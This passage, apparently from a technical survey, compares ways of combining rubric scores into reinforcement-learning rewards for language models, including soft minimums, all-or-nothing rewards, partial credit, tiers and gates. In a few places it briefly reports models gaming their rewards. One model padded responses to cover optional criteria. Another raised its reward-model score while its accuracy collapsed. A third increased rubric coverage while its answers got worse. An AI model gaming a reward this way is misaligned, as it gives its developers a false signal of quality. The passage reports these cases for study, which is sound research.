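To compare the rules, Varnai and Dimarogonas simulated a simple robot that had to visit each of two nearby regions at least once every four seconds. The learning algorithm tried variations of a controller, scored each attempt and moved towards the better ones, so it used no derivative of the score. A feedback controller could also guide the search. They ran each combination of rule and guidance 25 times. The table gives the share of runs that found a feasible solution.

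| Rule | No guidance | Weak guidance | Strong guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| New rule | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Arithmetic-geometric mean | 48% | 28% | 92% |

The new rule satisfied the task 20–25% faster than the minimum, but without guidance it found a feasible solution in fewer runs (15 against 21), which could be chance. The task had two apparent solutions, one of which required the robot to move slightly faster than it could. The new rule rewards partial progress, which may have led more runs towards that one.

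The arithmetic-geometric mean also lifts shadowing, but it did worst in every column. Varnai and Dimarogonas suspect that it rewards large gains on individual requirements too much, and that its jumps make it a poor fit for the learning algorithm.

The robot-arm study by Dhonthi and colleagues included log-sum-exp, with mixed results. Under one optimizer, log-sum-exp met every constraint in 10.0% of attempts, compared with 12.7% for the minimum. Under the other, the rates were 5.0% and 1.7%. A related metric, called smooth robustness, reached 29.9% and 3.5% under the same two optimizers. According to Welikala and colleagues, the two smooth metrics use the same log-sum-exp minimum and differ only in how they approximate the maximum, which robot tasks need for conditions such as "at some point". The soft minimum therefore cannot explain the increase from 10.0% to 29.9%. Dhonthi and colleagues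 also found that both metrics depend on scaling factors that need tuning for each problem.

### *C-MORAL*'s comparison with averaging

*C-MORAL* trained the language model Mistral-7B to modify molecules so that deficient properties improve by a set margin while adequate ones stay nearly unchanged. A molecule counts as a success if it meets all these conditions, and as a strict success if every property also reaches a fixed target. Some runs used GRPO with the geometric mean of the scores. Others used GDPO, which computes a separate advantage for each property, and combined these advantages with log-sum-exp.

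| Training | Success | Strict success | Similarity to original molecule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 33.7% | 14.4% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, plain average | 24.2% | 11.2% | 0.35 |
| GRPO, geometric mean | 39.7% | 17.1% | 0.58 |
| GRPO, geometric mean, S-shaped scores | 48.9% | 25.1% | 0.59 |
| GDPO, plain average | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.28 |
| GDPO, log-sum-exp | 37.3% | 15.6% | 0.57 |
| GDPO, log-sum-exp, S-shaped scores | 47.0% | 25.0% | 0.59 |

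Training with a plain average made the model worse than it was before. The paper attributes this to trade-offs between properties. For example, if the best achievable pairs of scores are (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1), a weighted sum is highest at one of the extremes whatever its weights, because the larger weight is at least 0.5 and the balanced option scores only 0.4. At $\beta=10$, the soft minimum gives the balanced option 0.33 and the extremes 0.

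The results do not show whether the geometric mean or log-sum-exp is better, because the two were tested with different algorithms and the higher scorer changes with the model. On tasks similar to the training data, the geometric mean led by 48.9% to 47.0% with Mistral, while log-sum-exp led by 43.4% to 40.3% with Llama. *C-MORAL* also reports no run with a hard minimum, so the table supports using a nonlinear rule instead of an average but gives no evidence that a smooth minimum beats a hard one. The same software predicted the properties during training and in the final test, so some of the gains may come from exploiting its errors.

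The log-sum-exp runs also differ from a soft minimum of scores because they apply the formula to advantages, with $\beta$ fixed at 1. With three properties, the cap on compensation is then $\log 3$, or 1.1 standard deviations, which is large for a group of four, where no advantage can exceed 1.73. A molecule can also be penalized for scoring lowest on a property that all four molecules satisfy comfortably, which would not happen with a minimum of the actual scores.

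The published formula also has an offset. If all four molecules are identical, each gets a combined advantage of $-\log 3$ instead of zero, so training makes them less likely. An implementation needs to subtract the group average again after combining the advantages.

### Choosing the sharpness

The simplest way to choose $\beta$ is to decide how large a lead $d$ in the worst score must always win, then set $\beta=\log(n)/d$ for $n$ criteria. There is little point in making $d$ smaller than the variation in the judge's scores for the same response. If those scores vary by 0.1 between attempts, a lead of 0.02 means little. Longer rubrics need a larger $\beta$. For $d=0.1$, seven criteria require a $\beta$ of 19.5 and twenty require 30.

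A larger $\beta$ limits compensation more tightly but weakens the signal from every criterion except the worst. For five criteria:

| $\beta$ | Compensation cap | Weight of a score 0.2 above the worst, relative to the worst | Pass/fail: gain from one failure to none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 50 | 0.03 | 0.00005 | 0.97 |

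Coarse scores make $\beta$ easier to choose. If a judge gives marks from 1 to 5 and the designer rescales them to run from 0 to 1, neighboring marks are 0.25 apart. With five criteria, a $\beta$ of 6.5 is then large enough that the response with the higher worst mark always wins, and the other marks only break ties. Two responses tie under the smooth approximation only if they have the same five marks in some order. When each mark is equally likely, this happens 1.3% of the time, whereas 52% of pairs tie under the minimum.

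Some designers may want to start with a low $\beta$, while the model fails many criteria, and raise it later. Varnai and Dimarogonas suggest varying their own setting during learning but did not test it, so the case for a schedule is still theoretical. The starting value matters because a model can learn early to make up for a bad score on one criterion with high scores on others. At $\beta=1$ with five criteria, a response that scores 0 on one criterion and 1 on the rest gets a higher reward (−0.90) than one that scores 0.6 on all five (−1.01). A more cautious schedule starts at the largest $d$ the designer would accept. With five criteria, going from $d=0.3$ to $d=0.1$ means raising $\beta$ from 5.4 to 16.1.

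With pass/fail scores and GRPO's usual normalization, $\beta$ cancels in groups where every response fails at least one criterion, so such a schedule changes almost nothing there. It has more effect without that normalization, as in Dr. GRPO, because the differences between failing responses then shrink in proportion to $1/\beta$.

Raising $\beta$ also raises the recorded reward, even when the model hasn't changed. Five scores of 0.5 give a reward of 0.34 at $\beta=10$ and 0.47 at $\beta=50$. A run that changes $\beta$ on a schedule should therefore log the plain minimum and each criterion's pass rate alongside the reward.

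## Deciding whether to reward partly correct answers

With pass/fail scores, a soft minimum can give partial credit, but the simplest way is an equal-weight sum, which rewards a response for the fraction of criteria it passes. The alternative is to keep the all-or-nothing reward. Some recent experiments support partial credit and others support all-or-nothing rewards, and a short calculation explains some of the disagreement.

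### Which criteria each rule pushes

A language model picks its words through a softmax, so a training step acts more directly on log-odds, $z=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, than on probabilities. A small rise $\delta$ in a criterion's log-odds raises its pass rate by about $p(1-p)\,\delta$, which is very little if the model almost always passes or almost always fails. Suppose that the criteria are independent and that training can move the log-odds of each one separately. The expected reward is the joint pass rate $P=\prod_k p_k$ under all-or-nothing and the average pass rate under the fraction. The expected push on criterion $j$ is then

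$$\frac{\partial P}{\partial z_j}=P(1-p_j)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial}{\partial z_j}\Big(\frac1n\sum_k p_k\Big)=\frac{p_j(1-p_j)}{n}.$$

For the fever rubric, this gives:

| Pass rate of the criterion | Push under all-or-nothing | Push under the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| 0.8 | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| 0.7 | 0.009 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 0.012 | 0.048 |
| 0.1 (urgent care) | 0.027 | 0.018 |

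Under all-or-nothing, urgent care again gets nine times the push of the easiest criterion. Under the fraction, the push is strongest on the criterion with a pass rate of 0.6, and urgent care gets no more than the criterion the model already passes 90% of the time. If training followed these expected pushes exactly, urgent care would reach a 50% pass rate under all-or-nothing in a little over half the time it would take under the fraction.

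This advantage depends on the other criteria. An all-or-nothing reward gives a criterion a stronger learning signal than rewarding the fraction of criteria passed only if the chance of passing all the others is above $1/n$. For urgent care, that chance is 0.30, compared with a threshold of 0.20. With twenty criteria at 0.8 each, the chance of passing the other nineteen is 0.014. Rewarding the fraction then gives every criterion a stronger signal, 0.008 compared with 0.002.

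### Why sampling can make the strict reward unusable

A real update estimates these pushes from a limited number of responses. If $x_j$ is 1 when a response passes criterion $j$ and 0 when it fails, and the baseline $b$ is the true average reward, each response contributes $(r-b)(x_j-p_j)$ to the estimate. Under an all-or-nothing reward, nearly all the information comes from the rare responses that pass every criterion. For every criterion, it therefore takes roughly $1/P$ responses for the expected push to be as large as the noise in its estimate.

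For urgent care in the running example, the exact figure is about 30 responses under all-or-nothing and 15 under the fraction. With twenty criteria, each with a pass rate of 0.8, the figures are 88 and 21. As more criteria are added at the same pass rates, the figure grows exponentially under all-or-nothing but only roughly in proportion to the number of criteria under the fraction. At a joint pass rate of one in a thousand, all-or-nothing needs about a thousand responses for even a very rough estimate.

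Small groups make this worse, because most of them contain no complete pass. Luck also matters more, so two runs with the same settings can end very differently. Each early success raises the joint pass rate and makes the next success more likely, while a run without early successes stays where it started.

### Evidence for rewarding only complete success

In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the two rules, and a hybrid reward that was half all-or-nothing and half fractional, by training Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. People wrote the training prompts, one fine-tuned model wrote a rubric for each prompt, and another judged each criterion as pass or fail. The researchers tested the trained models on their own benchmark of 1,645 conversations, whose expert-written rubrics average between 6 and 10 criteria in each of its three categories.

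| Reward | Complex instructions | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompts | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Hybrid | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Fraction | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

The paper suggests two reasons for the order of the averages. The all-or-nothing reward may encourage the model to meet every criterion instead of a subset, and the fractional reward may let in more noise from a judge that is not fully accurate on individual criteria. The benchmark also counts a response as a success only if it passes every criterion, so the all-or-nothing reward used the same measure as the test. A test based on the share of criteria passed might have ranked the three rewards differently.

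The individual columns are less clear than the averages. The fraction reward scored eight points higher than all-or-nothing on instructions from earlier turns, but on complex instructions it left the model eleven points worse than before training. A split this large suggests either a reporting error or a lot of variation between runs, and the paper gives no error bars. The hybrid's reported average is 55.7, but its three scores average 52.8, which would put it slightly below the fraction reward. The table supports all-or-nothing over the fraction reward on this benchmark, but it is weak evidence about mixtures.

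In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent training recipe that also rewards only complete success at following instructions. A team at Amazon used it to train an open model with 106 billion parameters. The instruction-following stage used 14,000 single prompts, each with two to six constraints that programs could check, and 13,000 conversations with an average of 2.7 criteria each, checked by programs or a judge. A response earned a positive reward only if it met every constraint or criterion that applied to it. After 90 steps with 16 responses per prompt, the share of *AdvancedIF* prompts with complete success rose from 45.5% to 62.9%. The score on IFBench, a test of precise formatting constraints, rose from 63.8 to 77.8.

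Several choices in the recipe keep the joint pass rate high enough for a strict reward. The rubrics are short, and three independent criteria with a pass rate of 0.8 each have a joint pass rate of 0.51, compared with 0.012 for twenty. The team dropped prompts that a stronger model could not pass in four attempts, which removed many impossible combinations. It also excluded criteria for desirable but optional content, which a strict rule would have made mandatory. When the team added about ten optional criteria per prompt, the model began writing long, repetitive responses aimed at covering as many of them as possible.

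In both cases the model already fully succeeded on about half of the benchmark before this training. Tyagi and colleagues started from a much lower success rate on their image prompts, where all-or-nothing training produced no improvement but a weighted sum helped. This pattern fits the calculation above, but the models, data and judges also differed, so the starting rate may not be the whole explanation.

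### How a mediocre answer can stall training

Partial credit can also do harm when there is no shortage of signal. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, prove that rewarding a mediocre answer can hold up training for an arbitrarily long time. In the simplest version of their setting, the logit of an answer $y$, the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability, changes at the rate

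$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\text{logit}(y)=\pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big),$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the answer's current probability and $V$ is the average reward. An answer can grow quickly because it is much better than average or because the model already gives it often.

In one of the paper's simulations, the best answer earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all the others earn −1. If the model starts with a probability of 0.05 for the best answer, 0.5 for the mediocre one and 0.45 for the others combined, the average reward is 0. The mediocre answer's logit then grows at a rate of 0.4 and the best answer's at only 0.05, even though the best answer earns more. As the mediocre answer's probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8, the rewards hardly vary and the gradient almost vanishes, so the model can still learn to prefer the best answer, but only slowly.

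The theorem compares this with a reward that gives the mediocre answer the lowest possible score and leaves everything else unchanged. If $\pi_0$ is the starting probability of the best answer, the time needed to get close to the best possible reward is

$$t_{\text{partial credit}}\ge C_1\,\pi_0^{-14/13},\qquad t_{\text{no credit}}\le C_2\,\pi_0^{-1}.$$

$C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on the rewards and on how close the model has to get. As $\pi_0$ approaches zero, the first of the two times exceeds the second by a number of steps that grows without bound.

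The assumptions are restrictive. There is one prompt with a fixed list of possible answers, and the training steps are infinitely small. Each answer has its own direction in parameter space, at right angles to the others, so making one answer more likely teaches the model nothing about another. The mediocre answer must also dominate from the start. With rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, its initial probability must be about 95% or more, and the best answer's must be less than 1 in 100,000.

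The bounds are also very loose. The two exponents differ by only 1/13, and with those rewards the formulas guarantee a delay only if $\pi_0$ is below roughly $10^{-59}$. The theorem therefore shows that partial credit can cause a long delay, but not how long it would be in practice. The evidence for ordinary probabilities comes from the paper's simulations, in which the model stalled at the mediocre answer with both exact and sampled gradients.

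The theorem assumes exact gradients, which favors the strict reward because every possible answer contributes to an exact gradient, however rare it is. In GRPO, an answer with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would hardly ever appear in a group of eight, so almost every group would provide no learning signal under a strict reward. The theorem therefore shows the danger of partial credit but not the main danger of all-or-nothing rewards.

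The theorem also shows that measurements taken before training can favor the wrong rule. Under its assumptions, the reward with partial credit starts with the larger spread, and training stalls because that spread later collapses. Anyone who compared only the share of informative groups in a pilot run would choose the reward that stalls. Bansal and colleagues' search-query results already showed that more signal alone does not ensure better training.

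### Similar answers can reverse the result

The log-odds calculation and the theorem give different results for partial credit. In the calculation, rewarding the fraction of criteria passed always pushes the model toward meeting the urgent care criterion, regardless of the other criteria. In the theorem, the best answer can become less likely because the mediocre one becomes more likely. The results differ because the theorem's two answers have nothing in common, while in the calculation a response that passes four criteria shares those four with a response that passes all five, so learning the first helps with the second.

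Shang and colleagues measure similarity by the inner product of the two answers' feature vectors, the directions in parameter space that raise their logits. They prove three further results:

- If the inner product is negative, making the mediocre answer more likely pushes the best one down directly. The stall lasts longer, and from some starting points the model never reaches the best answer at all.
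- If it is positive and large enough relative to the vectors' lengths, the mediocre answer does no such harm. The bound on the training time then depends on $\pi_0$ in the same way as it does when the mediocre answer gets the lowest reward.
- If the two answers are very similar, a strict reward can itself prevent success. Penalizing the mediocre answer pushes down the best one too, and the model never gets close to the best possible reward.

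Both situations are plausible for the fever rubric. If a response fails only because it omits one sentence about when to seek urgent care, it is nearly the same as a complete response, and partial credit should help. But if the model has two styles, a long reassuring one that covers the four easier criteria and a short directive one that covers urgent care, rewarding the first makes both the second style and the urgent-care advice rarer.

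### Experiments with pairs of constraints

To test this on language models, Shang and colleagues added the same two IFBench constraints, such as starting the response with a verb, to every prompt in a dataset of ordinary prompts. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO under two reward rules. One gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. Each step used 16 prompts with 96 responses per prompt, far more than in groups of eight.

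When the untrained model met the two constraints about equally often, partial credit and the strict reward both tended to work well. When it met one noticeably more often than the other, partial credit led the model to learn only the easier constraint, while the strict reward could teach both. The same pattern appeared with Llama-3.2-3B and OLMo-2-1B.

However, the strict reward was unreliable. In the unequal case, Qwen learned both constraints in about half of the runs and neither in the rest. The outcome varied even with a fixed random seed, because calculations on graphics processors are not perfectly repeatable. A designer would have to choose between learning one constraint and an even chance of learning both or neither. The strict reward may still be the better choice if only complete success is useful and training can easily be repeated, since three independent runs would have about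 an 88% chance of at least one success.

The partial-credit stall also suggests that the constraints interfered with each other. Once every response meets the easier constraint, the partial rewards are 0.5 and 1, which produce the same advantages as 0 and 1 after GRPO divides by the standard deviation. From then on, partial credit gives the same training signal for the harder constraint as the strict reward. If the model still fails to learn the harder constraint, a likely reason is that learning the easier one had already made successes on the harder one rarer, as the theorem predicts.

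With other constraint pairs in the paper's appendix, Qwen sometimes started out much more likely to meet one constraint than the other, yet learned both at a similar rate under partial credit. Under the strict reward, it also learned both constraints in some of those pairs but neither in others, often because its starting rate for meeting both was close to zero. A large gap between starting pass rates is therefore a sign that learning may stall under partial credit, but does not guarantee it.

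### The case for partial credit

*Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* argues generally for partial credit. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on questions from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents, with 5 to 10 weighted criteria per question. Only the judge saw the relevant passage. The reward was the share of the total weight that the response earned, and a response could earn part of the weight for a single criterion.

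They first argue that partial credit ranks imperfect answers, so training can build on a response that meets one of three criteria even when nearly all early responses fail. The trained model earned 71.7% of the available reward on questions it had not seen and also improved on four reasoning benchmarks not drawn from the documents. These gains are relative to the starting model, so they show that partial credit can work but not that it works better than a strict reward.

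The second argument is that adding up many criteria averages out random grading errors. If the error on each criterion is independent with variance $\tau^2$, and the weights $w_j$ sum to 1, the variance of the reward's error is

$$\tau^2\sum_j w_j^2=\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}},\qquad M_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_j w_j^2}.$$

With five equal weights, $M_{\text{eff}}$ is 5. Giving urgent care a weight of 0.6 and the others 0.1 each makes the pass margin positive, at 0.2, so the other criteria can't compensate for a failure on urgent care. But it also halves $M_{\text{eff}}$ to 2.5, so errors average out less. Bhattarai and colleagues also point out that errors shared by several criteria do not average out, for example when a judge is generous to any confident answer.

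Averaging makes the total more accurate but makes a change in any single criterion harder to detect. With $n$ equally weighted criteria, passing one more raises the reward by $1/n$, while the typical error shrinks only to $\tau/\sqrt n$. Relative to the noise, the effect of one criterion is therefore $\sqrt n$ times smaller than if the judge graded that criterion alone. In a rubric of twenty, the effect of a critical criterion is about 4.5 times smaller.

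This seems to contradict *AdvancedIF*, which suggests that the fraction is the noisier reward, but both claims can be right. Suppose a rubric has eight criteria, and the judge has a 5% chance of misjudging each one, whether or not the response meets it. One response meets all eight and another fails one.

| Recorded result | All-or-nothing | Fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Flawless response scores higher | 64% | 72% |
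| Tie | 35% | 23% |
| Flawless response scores lower | 1% | 5% |

Fractional reward ranks answers correctly more often than all-or-nothing reward, but it also reverses their order more often. Grading errors under all-or-nothing reward mostly produce ties, from which the model learns nothing. More of the errors under fractional reward train the model to prefer the worse answer.

GRPO can magnify these small mistakes. *Rufus-Air* includes a later stage that trains the model to search the web, where a judge gives partial credit between 0 and 1. Chang and colleagues note that because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, a lone response that beats the rest of a group of 16 by 0.1 gets the same advantage, +3.75, as one that beats them by a full point. A doubtful difference in partial credit then has as much influence as a real solution. The team compared two otherwise identical runs,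 one with the division and one without. The run without it scored higher at every matched evaluation, with scores from 55.8 to 64.8, compared with 49.7 to 58.7. This is a good reason to remove the division when a noisy judge gives partial credit.

### When to use which

The joint pass rate, measured for each prompt before training, is the most useful number for this decision. Multiplying it by the group size gives the expected number of complete passes per group. With two expected passes, about 87% of groups contain at least one, and all-or-nothing reward is practical. The fever rubric has only 0.24 expected passes in a group of eight, and the much larger groups it needs may be feasible for short answers but not for agents that run for hours. If the joint pass rate is zero on most prompts, larger groups don't help and some form of partial credit is necessary.

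| Condition | Favors all-or-nothing | Favors the fraction |
|---|---|---|
| Joint pass rate at the start | Complete passes appear regularly on most prompts | Complete passes are absent or very rare |
| Gap between criteria | One criterion is much rarer, but complete passes still occur | Pass rates are similar |
| Group size | Large groups are affordable | Only small groups are affordable |
| Grader noise | Small differences in partial credit are mostly noise | The grader often fails good work, and its errors are independent |

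These conditions conflict for the fever rubric. Answers meet the urgent-care criterion much less often than the others, which favors all-or-nothing reward, but the joint pass rate is too low for small groups, which favors partial credit. With fractional reward, the model would probably master the four easier criteria first. That would raise the joint pass rate from 0.03 to 0.1, provided that urgent-care advice did not become rarer. A designer can check this by plotting the urgent-care pass rate separately during the run. If it falls while the total reward rises, partial credit is moving the model away from complete answers.

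Rewarding the fraction of criteria met also lets a response make up for failing the urgent-care criterion by meeting the others, while an all-or-nothing reward treats every criterion as critical. A designer can instead use tiers or soft gates, which can give partial credit while keeping the reward low for a response that fails a critical criterion.

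## Designing partial credit so that failing a critical criterion still costs

Several designs give partial credit but limit the reward for a response that fails a critical criterion. Their pass margins are easy to calculate but describe only the reward. GRPO rescales rewards within each group before the model learns from them, which can undo much of the limit's effect.

### Separate tiers for passing and failing

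The simplest design gives failing responses a band of rewards that lies entirely below the band for passing ones. For the fever rubric, let $f$ be the share of the four non-critical criteria that a response meets, and set

$$r=\begin{cases}0.2f & \text{if the response fails urgent care}\\ 0.6+0.4f & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

The best failing response scores 0.2 and the worst passing one scores 0.6, so the pass margin is 0.4. The margin is −0.6 for the equal-weight sum and 0.2 for the hard gate. In the running example's group, where all eight responses fail the urgent-care criterion, the rewards now range from 0.1 to 0.2 instead of all being 0.

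Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, use tiers for mathematics in a method called HERO. A rule-based checker decides whether the final answer is correct, and a reward model (a network trained to score answers) ranks the responses within each tier. If $\rho$ is a response's reward-model score, rescaled to run from 0 for the lowest score in its tier to 1 for the highest, the reward is

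$$\hat r=\begin{cases}-\alpha+2\alpha\rho & \text{if the checker rejects the answer}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta\rho & \text{if it accepts it.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha=\beta=0.05$, failing responses earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05, which leaves a gap of 0.9 between the two ranges. This gap separates correct from incorrect answers only when the checker judges them correctly. On 750 answers to problems that are hard to check, one of the rule-based checkers never accepted a wrong answer but accepted only 68.4% of the correct ones. Under HERO, a wrongly rejected answer earns at most 0.05, though the reward model can still rank it highest among the rejected answers.

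Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems with easily checked answers. On four benchmarks of the same kind, HERO averaged 62.0, compared with 58.3 for the checker alone and 56.4 for the reward model alone. Weighted sums of the two signals scored at most 58.7, probably because the reward model's raw scores have no fixed upper limit. In a run that used only the reward model to train on hard-to-check problems, the average reward score rose from below 5 to over 30 while accuracy on a standard test fell from about 75% to almost nothing. Unless the designer rescales such scores, no fixed weight guarantees a positive margin.

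Grading the failing responses helped more than grading the passing ones. On 250 hard-to-check problems, accuracy was 62.2% with no grading within tiers, 65.2% with grading only among passing responses, 68.4% with grading only among failing ones, and 73.2% with both. The best band width depended on the data. Widening the bands from 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the average on the easily checked benchmarks from 62.0 to 59.4, but when half the training problems were hard to check, a width of 0.1 did better than either.

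### A gate that tolerates one partial failure

Yu and colleagues apply a mask to their weighted sum that sets the reward to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, but allows one to be only partly met. The worst response the mask allows has one essential criterion half met and the others fully met. If every response the mask allows counts as a pass, the pass margin is the total weight of the essential criteria minus half the weight of the heaviest one. With three essential and two additional criteria, all weighted 0.2, the margin is 0.5.

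The tolerance restores a good deal of signal. If a judge scores three essential criteria 0, 0.5 or 1, four of the 27 possible combinations pass the mask, compared with one for a gate that requires full marks. If all combinations were equally likely, the share of groups of eight in which every reward is 0 would fall from 74% to 28%.

Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues also stretch each criterion's scores within the group. If no response scores above a threshold and at least one scores below it, the stretched scores run from 0 to 0.5, so that the best failing response does not get a full score. But the mask allows a single 0.5. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, there is one essential criterion, and all eight responses fail it with scores between 0.1 and 0.4. The formula raises the 0.4 to 0.5, so that response passes the mask and receives credit for its other criteria. This gives the group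 signal about the essential criterion, because only the response closest to meeting it avoids a zero. However, it also makes the gate depend on the other responses in the group. If the group's scores run from 0.4 to 1, a response at 0.6 drops to 0.33 and receives nothing, even though its original score was above the threshold.

The full method averaged 77.7, 78.1 and 78.2 on 15 visual benchmarks with three training sets, compared with 76.4, 76.4 and 77.4 for training on a final-answer check. The full method also includes more careful grading, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the mask.

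### Reducing credit that depends on a missed criterion

Some criteria mean little unless another one holds. Credit for using evidence, for example, should shrink if the facts are wrong. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, build such dependencies into a method called GEAR. A graph, drawn up before training, links each criterion to the criteria it depends on, which are its parents. If $p_i$ is the judge's probability that criterion $i$ holds, the adjusted probability and the reward are

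$$q_i=p_i\prod_{j\in \mathrm{Pa}(i)}\big(q_j+(1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big),\qquad R=\frac{\sum_i w_i q_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}.$$

The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of its credit that a criterion keeps when parent $j$ fails. Its default is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one, and 0 when the criterion applies only if the parent holds. Setting every factor to 1 gives the ordinary weighted sum, and setting a factor to 0 gives a hard gate if the scores are pass/fail.

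Suppose a designer makes urgent care a prerequisite for the other four fever criteria. This goes beyond the method's purpose, since plain language does not depend on urgent-care advice in meaning, but it shows how small the factor has to be. If the critical criterion has weight $w_c$, the worst passing response earns $w_c$ and the best failing one $\lambda(1-w_c)$. The pass margin is

$$w_c-\lambda(1-w_c),$$

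which is +0.04 with the strong default and −0.28 with the weak one. It is positive only if $\lambda$ is below 0.25. With ten equally weighted criteria the limit is 0.11, and even the strong default lets a failing response win.

GEAR also softens the effect of a doubtful verdict. If the judge gives urgent care a probability of 0.5 and the prerequisite is strong, the other criteria keep 60% of their credit.

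Lv and colleagues compared the rules on benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, with three runs each.

| Average score | Hard gating | Weighted sum | GEAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 64.0 | 66.4 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64.1 | 66.6 | 73.9 |

Hard gating did worse than the weighted sum in all six model-benchmark pairs, which fits the argument that gates lose signal. But these scores measure only overall quality. The medical benchmark was HealthBench, where *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* found that rubric coverage can rise while answers get worse on physicians' criteria. More direct evidence comes from a diagnostic that measures credit given when a prerequisite is missing. GEAR reduced this credit by 96.5% relative to the weighted sum.

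### Requiring only related criteria to pass together

An all-or-nothing reward treats the whole rubric as one unit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes dividing it into two to five groups of criteria that belong together, such as ruling out an emergency or deciding where to send the patient. For pass/fail scores $s_i$ and criterion groups $I_k$ with combined weights $\tilde w_k$ that add up to 1, the reward and the gain from raising one pass rate are

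$$\tilde R=\sum_k\tilde w_k\prod_{i\in I_k}s_i,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathbb E[\tilde R]}{\partial p_i}=\tilde w_k\prod_{j\in I_k,\;j\ne i}p_j,$$

where the second formula assumes that the criteria pass independently. A criterion therefore pays in proportion to the chance that the rest of its criterion group holds. The fever rubric shows how much this depends on the division. One option puts urgent care with temperature and age, and another puts it with the two easiest criteria. In both cases the remaining two criteria form a second unit.

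| Criterion (pass rate) | Sum | Urgent care with temperature and age | Urgent care with plain language and fluids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain language (0.9) | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Fluids (0.8) | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| Temperature (0.7) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| Child's age (0.6) | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.28 |
| Urgent care (0.1) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.43 |

The first division makes more clinical sense, but it rewards plain language and fluids most. By this calculation, the incentive for urgent care is strongest when the model already meets the other criteria in its group.

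A response that fails the urgent care criterion can still earn 0.4 from the other unit. A response that passes it but misses another criterion in the same unit may earn nothing, so the pass margin for urgent care alone is −0.4. If the designer treats all three criteria in that unit as critical, the margin is +0.2.

The method also adds a failure clause to each criterion group, which names something that voids the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. In the paper's test with edited answers, adding a needless high-risk test changed the reward by +0.3 points under the sum, −1.4 with grouping alone and −5.8 with the complete method. Deleting the key recommendation changed it by −0.9, −0.8 and −2.2, respectively, so grouping alone did not increase the penalty for that omission.

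After training, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36.8 on the physicians' criteria with the complete method and 26.0 with the weighted sum, while the 8-billion-parameter model scored 45.8 and 29.5, respectively. The smaller model's coverage of the rubric also improved, from 32.1 to 35.0. However, the method recovered less than half of the 28 points the smaller model lost on the physicians' criteria under the weighted sum.

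### Counting an easy reward only after a harder one

Another way to give priority to a hard criterion is to withhold an easier reward until a response reaches a threshold on it. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, write this as

$$\tilde r_{\text{easy}}=\begin{cases}r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}}\ge t\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

and compare it with changing the weights. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens, with one point for a correct answer and up to one for staying within the limit. A smaller model trained on the same task, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, learned to be brief within about 100 steps, while its accuracy initially fell.

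On AIME, a set of competition problems, reducing the weight of the length reward to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers by no more than 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference, even though the pass margin was already positive at 0.75, where a wrong, short answer earned 0.75 and a correct, long one earned 1.

Giving the length reward only when the answer is correct raises the margin to 1 at full weight, and the effect was larger. In the table, GDPO is the variant of GRPO that normalizes each reward separately.

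| AIME | Accuracy | Overlong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GRPO, conditioned | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Once the length reward depended on correctness, changing its weight also had a more predictable effect.

A conditioned reward gates the easy criteria on the hard one, so it restores no signal when the hard criterion is pass/fail and every response fails it. But the hard criterion's own score is not gated. If a judge scores urgent care from 0 to 1 with a threshold of 0.5, failing responses at 0.1 and 0.4 get different rewards, and the partial credit goes to the criterion the model needs to learn. The margin is then close to zero, because a response just below the threshold earns almost as much as one that just reaches it and meets no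 other criterion.

### Rejecting whole groups instead of changing rewards

A gate can also decide whether the model learns from a group at all. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Reasoning Optimization*, use a reward called R3, which measures how probable the model finds a reference answer after its own reasoning. Rubric criteria don't enter this reward. They accept or reject the whole group by two tests:

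- At least one response in the group must meet each criterion.
- The top 25% of responses by R3 must each meet at least 60% of the criteria.

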